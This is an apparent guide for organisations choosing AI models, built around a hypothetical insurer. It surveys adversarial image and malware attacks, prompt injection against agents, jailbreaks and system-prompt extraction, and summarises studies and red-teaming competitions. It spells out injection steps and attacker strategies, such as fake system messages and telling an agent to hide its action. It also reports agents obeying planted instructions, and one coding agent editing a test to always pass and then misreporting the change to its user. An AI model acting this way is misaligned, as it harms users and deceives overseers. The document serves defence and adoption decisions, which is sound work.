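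Researchers use the ℓ∞ bound partly for convenience, because everyone can agree that tiny changes to an image leave its correct label unchanged. But an attacker has no reason to respect the bound. A fraudster can break it by pasting a dent onto a door with an image editor, which changes a small area by a large amount. They can also crop the photograph, blur it or take it in bad light. For physical objects, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that attackers usually need much larger changes than in digital images, because the changes have to survive the camera, the distance and the lighting.

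Bounds on how much an attacker may change the input make even less sense for malware. As Nasr and colleagues point out, no person looks at a file to judge whether its bytes seem normal. If the program still does its damage, it is as useful to the attacker with a thousand bytes changed as with ten. Nasr and colleagues still report the number of bytes changed, as a rough measure of difficulty.

The insurer would receive the classifier as a file, so it could run AutoAttack itself on photographs from past claims. An undefended classifier will probably score close to zero, which wouldn't distinguish it from most of its competitors. The test is more useful for checking a supplier's claim that its model is robust.

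### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Traffic signs are the best-studied case outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign reader. Later attacks had high success rates against academic models, but hardly anyone tested them on commercial cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from leading brands. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available substitute models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph in an empty rooftop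 car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and substitute model.

Of 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the other two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. The published rates also did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% accounted for one of the two successes. Both successes were against the same car's reading of stop signs.

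Some of the 28 combinations may work occasionally, because three runs are few. An attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts all sales of the brands involved, not just the models they tested. Still, it seems safe to conclude that an attack that works in a paper will usually fail on a given car, and that an adopter can't tell which cars are exceptions without testing them.

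Wang and colleagues think a design they call spatial memorisation is part of the explanation. They showed three of the cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. The cars still retained the sign and its location. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it succeeds at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, its overall chance of success is only 35%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results in this way, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

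Spatial memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. The carmakers may have trained better models than the academic ones, or used maps or other checks.

The same design makes the opposite attack easier, because an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, they would succeed at least once 65% of the time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that resemble advertisements or graffiti but that recognition systems detect as traffic signs. In tests, two commercial cars misread the pictures in 97% of passes, with ten passes per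 scenario. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van and make a car brake for no reason.

Two of the researchers worked on both studies, and the results do not conflict. For the commercial cars in these tests, hiding a real sign looks hard, but making the car detect a nonexistent one looks easy. An adopter who asked only about resistance to "sign attacks" would miss this difference.

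The effect of an attack also depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which a detector under attack missed more than 70% of signs or objects, but the complete driving system, including tracking, planning and control, behaved normally.

### What attackers do in practice

Most people who evade recognition models for money have probably never computed a gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the logos and login forms of well-known companies. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because their classification was uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about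 half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

The researchers found simple tricks, and some pages used several. Attackers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred its logo in 23, cropped it in 20, and left out the company's name altogether in 16. The researchers saw no sign that attackers had used gradients, though they acknowledge that they couldn't rule it out.

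The sample's more important weakness is probably that it contains only pages that made the detector unsure. The detector would confidently label a well-made adversarial example harmless, and no analyst would see it, so this method would miss the most successful attacks of that kind. Still, the simple tricks work well enough to cause trouble, and none of them falls within the bounds that RobustBench tests.

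Attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, and it includes the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. Spammers don't learn which layer stopped them, and the first layer blocks rapid repeated queries. A candidate classifier with poor robust accuracy may therefore be adequate behind such layers.

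However, limiting queries may not be enough. In a 2021 contest that the same study analyses, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven. The winners used only 320 queries because they knew in detail how web pages work, but the work took two people 42 days. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated script and little human effort. A strict query limit would have hindered the fourth-placed team but barely affected the winners.

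Academic research has paid little attention to these conditions. Of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% used image data and only 20% experimented on real systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders normally can't query models that detect network intrusions or see their gradients, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

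### Malware filters and face detection

Gmail is the clearest exception, a production system where a gradient attack made sense. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware and then uses Magika, along with simpler rules, to send each file to a specialised scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind changed bytes that a file does not need, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in each of seven common formats. A malicious PDF could then go to a scanner for another file type, which would not detect the malware.

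The researchers also tested the full attack by sending one malicious PDF through Gmail. They had to choose a sample that popular antivirus products already missed. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the extension. The experiment showed that the attack was possible under these conditions, but it did not measure a success rate for the whole system.

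The attack was so effective because Gmail was using the same Magika weights that Google had published. Google has since deployed a modified version with secret parameters. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes could fool this version only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the model hard enough to fool that attackers would do better to look elsewhere, rather than fully robust.

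Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against most companies, because an attacker who has stolen the weights usually has easier ways to do harm. But attackers don't need to steal weights that are public, as in the Gmail case. Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models where customers receive the product and can take it apart. Their example is the antivirus product Cylance. Outsiders extracted its list of trusted programs and could make it classify malware as harmless by adding text from that list. The insurer should ask its supplier who else can get the photograph classifier, since a fraudster could practise on a copy bought under another name.

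Attacks on academic malware classifiers carry over only partly to commercial products. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds code to a malicious program while leaving all the original code in place. In the paper's tests, three commercial antivirus engines, in their April 2026 versions, missed 14% to 18% of 5,029 altered programs. An older attack of the same type did about as well. These success rates are low for a single attempt but may be enough for a criminal who can generate thousands of variants.

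Antivirus products differ greatly in how well they detect malware that has been altered to evade them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested altered malware on VirusTotal, a service that at the time scanned files with 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, but some others missed many samples from most of the attack tools. An adopter can therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing the right malware detector.

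Laboratory results seem to exaggerate the threat to face recognition. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. The pattern works much less well on models other than the one it was designed for. A guard can also see it, so the hat might draw attention to someone trying to avoid it. The second objection is weaker for cameras that nobody watches.

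### Models that read both images and text

A multimodal model, one that accepts both images and text, is vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples and to instructions written inside an image.

Attacks on closed multimodal models were fairly unreliable until *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a transfer attack called O-Attack. The attacker picks a photograph to alter and a second image that the model should "see" in its place. The attacker then adjusts the photograph's pixels, within an ℓ∞ bound, until three open versions of CLIP represent it much as they represent the second image and its captions. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions in a common form. Earlier attacks compared only the output of CLIP's final layer. O-Attack also uses several of the layers before it, which Nie and colleagues found carry the meaning of an image in a form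 that different models share.

Across ten commercial models, an average of 77.1% of attempts succeeded, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks using the same versions of CLIP. The attackers prepared the images without querying the commercial models. The success rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6, so choosing between these three would have given an adopter almost no protection. A likely reason is that the models have all learned to represent images in much the same way. FAR.AI, by contrast, found large differences between models when it attacked their safeguards.

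The attacks also work through consumer products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the browser versions of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's assistants. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a dog as a set of tools. These are selected examples and don't show how often the attacks succeed.

A fraudster could therefore try to make the insurer's multimodal model describe an undamaged bumper as dented, and could prepare the photograph without first filing any claims. The risk is probably greater for companies that use such a model to filter uploads, because people who want to post forbidden images, unlike fraudsters, can't use a different picture instead. Nie and colleagues showed that altered unsafe images can pass content moderation.

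When Nie and colleagues told models to reason for longer before answering, the attack still worked and was sometimes more effective. They have published their code, so an adopter can try the attack on its own images with each candidate.

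## Prompt injection against assistants and agents

A claimant can attack the insurer's email agent simply by writing to it, which is easier than altering or finding an image that will fool the insurer's photograph classifier.

### Why a model can't enforce the boundary

A model receives instructions and outside material as one stream of tokens, which is David C's main contrast with SQL injection. Special marker tokens show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' results begin, but the model processes these markers like any other tokens. Training can teach the model to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, but this learned tendency can fail on text that differs from the training examples.

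The work that people give to agents makes the problem harder, because emails are full of legitimate requests and an assistant that ignored them all would be useless. If a claimant asks the insurer to pay into a new account, the agent should recognise the request, check whether this person may make it, and perhaps act on it. A thief could send exactly the same sentence, and the text alone often doesn't show who sent it or what that person is entitled to.

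### One injection from start to finish

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents. In one scenario, the victim uses an assistant to keep up with email. A successful attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim what looks like a marketing email. It contains text telling the assistant to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of any summary.
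2. The victim asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls its email tool, and the program adds the results, including the attacker's message, to the prompt.
3. The model generates its next output from the victim's request and all the emails together. If the planted text has enough influence, the output is a call to the tool that marks messages as read.
4. The program runs the call, because the assistant has permission to mark messages as read.
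5. The model writes a summary of the other emails. The victim sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

The organisers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, and the victim would have to read the log of tool calls to notice this one.

### Where the text can enter

Any tool an agent uses can return text written by an attacker, not only tools that read documents, emails and web pages. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that manage computer networks, also lists support tickets, logs and runbooks (written operating procedures) as entry points. In a test by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 was working as a sales agent and read a customer record containing a fake internal note. The agent's instructions were to treat such fields as passive data and never obey them, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals.

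Coding agents read comments, configuration files, documentation and descriptions of proposed changes, and on a public project strangers can contribute to all of these. In one competition scenario, a project's documentation claimed that a test was unreliable and that contributors should edit it so that it always passed. The agent made the edit and told its user that this improved the test's stability.

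Tool descriptions are a less obvious entry point. A model reads them to learn what each tool does, but they can also contain instructions about other tools. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which the firm Invariant Labs offered a tool that supplied a random fact each day. After the user installed it, its description changed to include directions for using the user's WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so a separate approval for the malicious one would not have helped. Adopters should therefore recheck a tool's description whenever its supplier changes it.

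Some agents operate a computer through screenshots, so an attacker can reach them with any text on the screen. The competition's organisers put such text in advertisements, sidebars and product pages. One participant used a fake developer's note about a faulty button to try to make an agent buy three packs of coffee instead of one, but the agent bought the right pack. A filter that reads only a page's text could miss an instruction in a picture.

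Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. In a 2024 demonstration cited by Dziemian and colleagues, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. SmarterArticles reports that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust in every session. Deleting the original email or web page does not remove the stored instructions.

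### What attackers write

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, and the average attempt combined about four of them. Many attackers imitated other parts of the prompt by writing fake system messages, user replies, tool results or reasoning in the model's style. Others claimed authority or urgency, gave a plausible business reason, threatened a penalty, or encoded the text to hide it from people. Attackers also often told the agent not to mention what it had done.

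Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts, and emotional appeals the lowest, at 1.6%. Most strategies fell between 3% and 4%. The choice of model made much more difference than the choice of strategy, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Fake reasoning may have been the most successful strategy because the organisers had switched off most models' own reasoning for the competition.

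Some injected texts worked almost unchanged in very different situations. The most successful template described everything around it as a simulation and the template itself as the control panel. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker doesn't need a new trick for each target if a template like this is in circulation.

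### What training can do

*AgentSys* (2026) divides defences into those trained into the model, those that inspect incoming content, and those that limit what untrusted content can affect. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. Some methods teach the model to take instructions only from one designated part of the prompt.

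Developers also use adversarial training, as they do for image classifiers. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to follow them. The quality of the training attacks matters. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

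Meta trained its open-weight model SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injection, and standard attack templates failed against it completely. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) then tested it with an automated attacker that kept revising its text, and the attacker succeeded in 21.88% of trials. Human attackers also succeeded against the model in at least 25 of the competition's scenarios. An adopter should therefore give little weight to a supplier's report that a model resists a fixed list of known attacks.

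### What others add around the model

A detector is usually a smaller model that reads incoming content and flags possible injections before the main model acts on them. Anthropic's detectors look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. A detector trained on known attacks may miss the same instruction in new words. David C particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Marking outside text as data, with delimiters or an encoding, adds little overhead but still relies on the model to treat the marked text differently.

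Action checks run after the model has asked to use a tool. Ordinary software can compare the request with a list of tools allowed for the task, or refuse to pay into an account that the insurer has not verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this enforced limit determines how far an undetected malicious instruction can spread. If the rule is right, the check works equally well however persuasive the attacker's text is.

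The most thorough designs keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In the insurer's case, one model would see only the insurer's instructions and plan the steps, such as finding the claim, extracting the requested change and drafting a reply. Another model, with no tools, would read the email and fill in a few named values. Software would carry out the plan and track where each value came from, so it could refuse to send a medical report to an address found in an email. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs of this kind in 2025.

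An attacker can still give such a system a false value, like their own account number, but can't add a step to the plan. The system is less flexible, though, because the planning model has to choose the steps before the system reads the email. This suits routine claims much better than letters that raise unexpected problems.

David C passes on a simpler rule, from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a claimant's email could then view that claimant's file and add a document to it, as the claimant could on the insurer's website. It could not open anyone else's file or approve a payment.

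### What comes with the bare model

An adopter who downloads an open-weight model gets only the resistance it acquired in training, and must add any other defences. Protection is less predictable for hosted models because a provider or reseller may add filters, so the same model can be better protected from one seller than from another. The competition's organisers had to ask some providers to switch off filters that ran by default. When Chen and colleagues tested an older Claude model through the reseller OpenRouter, they found that the service added a layer of Amazon's filters.

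Finished products often include safeguards designed for one purpose. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, and the extension's latest safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. An insurer that buys access to the model to build its own email agent can't assume it will get the lower figure. It should ask whether a published rate includes safeguards and whether the service it plans to buy comes with them.

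Permission checks and separation designs never come with a bare model, because they depend on the adopter's own tools and rules. Anthropic, for example, cannot know which bank accounts the insurer has verified. The adopter has to build these protections or buy an agent product that includes them, and then configure them.

### The competition

The competition gives the broadest comparison of models' own resistance to injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

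Gray Swan built 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Each scenario had an ordinary task for the agent, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a specific harmful action. The published success rates exclude four scenarios that belonged to a trial round.

In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer to the user. The attack failed if the answer revealed the injection or the action. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation.

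Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. The Claude and GPT models resisted attacks clearly better than the rest. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

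Because these rates count only concealed attacks, they are lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. For Opus 4.5 that share was about a quarter, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the insurer's agent pays a thief and reports the payment honestly, the money may still be gone, so the higher rates are more relevant to an adopter whose agent can take irreversible actions.

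The type of agent also made a difference:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools such as email or shopping | 18 | 4.82% |
| Operates a computer through screenshots | 8 | 3.13% |
| Writes and edits code | 15 | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because their scenarios used real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the other types of agent might also do better in real use than in these tests. The ranking of agent types varied between models, and both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were weakest when operating a computer.

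The competition results don't strongly support the view that more capable models are safer, or the argument in *AgentSys* that models become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability, although larger models in the Claude family did resist better.

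### How far to trust the rates

The attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, sometimes including the identifier of a particular email. Most outsiders writing to the insurer would have to guess these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that must succeed in a single turn. They did not test attackers who continue a conversation and adapt to each reply, which anyone emailing the insurer's agent could do.

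Effort was also uneven. Participants chose their own targets, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Some adapted attacks that had already worked on another model. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have systematically higher success rates. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

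Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the study's authors. However, participants saw only random names for the models, which makes deliberate favouritism by attackers unlikely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to inform users about models they might adopt.

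The rates apply to models without outside filters and usually without the step-by-step reasoning that many adopters would leave on. Kimi K2 was somewhat more resistant with reasoning than without it, but that is only one model. Developers have since replaced many of the 13 models.

### Attacks travel from strong models to weak ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had first succeeded against.

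| Model originally beaten | Attacks | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against more vulnerable models |

Many attacks failed when repeated, even against the model they had already beaten, because a model's output varies from run to run. This makes the 44% to 81% in the first row more striking, since an attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 was often about as likely to work on a model its author had not targeted as on Opus 4.5 itself.

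Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on strong models exploit weaknesses common to all instruction-following models, whereas simpler tricks are enough for weak models. Part of the explanation may be that the attackers who beat Opus 4.5 were probably more skilled, and 44 attacks are a small sample. Either way, a weak model isn't safe just because it is obscure, because attackers can develop their text on a strong model that anyone can rent and then use it on the weak one.

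The one-way pattern also differs from what Nie and colleagues found with altered images. Attackers prepared those images on open models, and the images fooled all the leading commercial ones. Someone who practises injections on an open-weight model as weak as Qwen3 VL will mostly learn to beat other weak models.

Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that adopters can conveniently run on candidate models. These attacks worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so a closed candidate will probably resist them whether it is one of the strongest or only average. The full set of 2,679 attacks is more informative, although most of them came from weaker models. Their success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL. Gray Swan offers tests on the full set on request.

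### Whether anyone can fix it

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally repair such a program by making it check whose authority it is acting on, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", which can't be repaired this way. SQL injection led to years of website break-ins, even though programmers could prevent it completely. David C fears a similar wave from prompt injection, which has no complete fix. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

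The recent gains are still large. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. The chance of at least one success was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, and 16.5% against the best model from another developer. In Anthropic's own browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

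PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* still reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from finding successful attacks, much as Anthropic benefits from reporting low attack success rates. But even a few genuine successes show that prompt injection remains a problem.

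These gains don't refute David C's argument, which is about guarantees rather than rates. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs the blog, also holds that injection can't be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the research behind the general claim is really about jailbreaks, and that a new kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. That is possible, but David C's claim covers only current language models, which are the only ones an adopter can choose from now.

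For the insurer, a rate as low as Opus 5's could make an agent that drafts replies for staff quite safe, since an attacker would have to get past both the model and an employee. It gives the insurer less reason to let the agent change bank details on its own, because a thief can send far more than 15 emails and needs only one to work.

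## Attacks by the user: jailbreaks, leaked instructions and forced costs

The user, who is usually the victim of a prompt injection, is the attacker in a jailbreak, and the harm falls on the operator or a third party. Suppose the insurer also opens a chatbot on its website, where anyone can ask about policies and claims. A visitor might get the chatbot to insult customers, promise cover that a policy excludes, or explain how to stage a collision.

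Jailbreaks matter most for public chatbots and firms that give regulated financial, legal or medical advice. They also matter for services used by children, who may get past a limit meant to protect them. OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 separately for jailbreaks and for content unsuitable for users under 18, and an organisation choosing a model for children needs both results.

An adopter can worry much less about user attacks if only a few trusted employees will use the model. The employer knows who they are and can log what they ask, and they have little reason to attack their own tool. An employee who wanted dangerous instructions would also have easier sources, such as open-weight models fine-tuned not to refuse.

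### How jailbreaks work

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research to attribute such attacks to two weaknesses. First, developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that helping seems to matter more. Second, safety training covers only some forms of input, so a model that would refuse a request in plain English may answer the same request when it is put in an unusual form.

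A user can reframe a forbidden request to exploit the conflict between helping and refusing. They present it as fiction or research, ask the model to play a role, or claim to be entitled to the answer. A user can also apply pressure gradually over a conversation, by starting with harmless questions and going a little further each time, or by splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless separately. Writing the request in a rare language or an encoding lets the user exploit gaps in safety training.

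Automated search can combine all of these. A program writes many versions of a request, checks the model's responses and keeps revising those that come closest to working. Attackers particularly value a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many forbidden requests, because other people can reuse it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find one that bypassed GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

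### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety benchmarks send a model one hostile prompt and score the reply. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared this method with attacks that continue over several turns. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could reword a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The models had no operator instructions or added filters.

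The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against nine of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
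| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models' ranking by resistance changed a great deal between single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite ranked twelfth of 15 on single prompts but first on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 looked about 23 times as resistant as Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but the two were nearly level in conversations. Someone who chose a model for a public chatbot by its single-prompt score could easily pick the wrong one.

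Longer conversations can't make the Nova models safer, despite their lower multi-turn rates, because an attacker could always open with the single prompt that works. The two tests must have used different kinds of requests or attacks of different strength. Single prompts succeeded most often at producing hate speech, profanity and "specialized advice", while the multi-turn categories included murder and bomb threats. The table is therefore better for comparing models within a column than for measuring how much extra turns help an attacker.

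Across the 15 models, 23.18% of single prompts for specialised advice succeeded. For a regulated business, this figure may matter more than any average.

The attacker's strategy mattered less than the choice of model, as in the prompt-injection competition. Average success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo, a form of gradual escalation, to 29.89% for role play. Within each strategy, success rates differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least resistant models. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so adopters should test a candidate with the settings they plan to use.

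Cisco benefits from alarming results, since it sells security products and its study recommends that buyers ask for or commission multi-turn tests. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier Cisco study used the company's own AI Defense tool. That study found multi-turn attacks on open-weight models two to ten times as successful as single prompts. Conley and Chang also chose some prompts because they were known to work well, so their rates don't predict how often ordinary attackers will succeed.

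Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, but the big changes in rank are much too large to be. Developers have since released newer models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges.

### A bare API and the developer's own app

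Adopters usually reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Testing the same model in the developer's own app means testing a different system, because the app adds the developer's instructions and often more classifiers. The developer may also watch for suspicious accounts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also uses automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

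An adopter using the API writes its own instructions and gets whatever safeguards the model's developer applies to the API. Those safeguards are likely to focus on severe harms, such as help with weapons, and wouldn't normally stop a chatbot from misstating an insurance policy.

Classifiers can hide how rarely the underlying model refuses dangerous requests, as a test of OpenAI's latest flagship shows. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received several versions of the model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that asks an agent to get around the screening of DNA orders. An early version with its system-level biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with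 a harmless one but still helped with the method, which someone could then apply to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers still off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so a tester who saw only those would not have known that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because attackers may get past the classifiers and developers may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

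This was one task in one field. An adopter usually can't ask for a version without classifiers, but it can ask the developer how much a model's refusals depend on them and whether they apply to every API customer. The answers may differ by developer. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that most of the models it analysed relied on outside moderation for their refusals rather than on their own behaviour.

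### Getting at the hidden instructions

An operator normally gives a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that its users don't see. Users may try to extract it out of curiosity, to copy the service, or to plan another attack. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, 31 of 75 extraction attempts succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues built an agent that tried different questions until it got consistent answers about a model's instructions. By this measure it succeeded against all 41 commercial models it tried, and it needed only one question for 33 of them. The success rate overstates how much leaked, because only 2% of the results were word for word and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic principles. Eleven models named the wrong developer, so consistent answers can be wrong. Some answers may also have described the model's training rather than any hidden text.

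A controlled experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They wrote system prompts for four leading models and scored how closely the extracted text matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.719 without a defence and 0.676 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it. A long description of known extraction methods reduced the average to 0.587. The simple instruction did not help Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose slightly from 0.600 to 0.616.

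System prompts can be harder to extract from modern services. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an older attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when users could see only the final answer. They then built a stronger attack, so length and output filtering probably won't protect a prompt for long.

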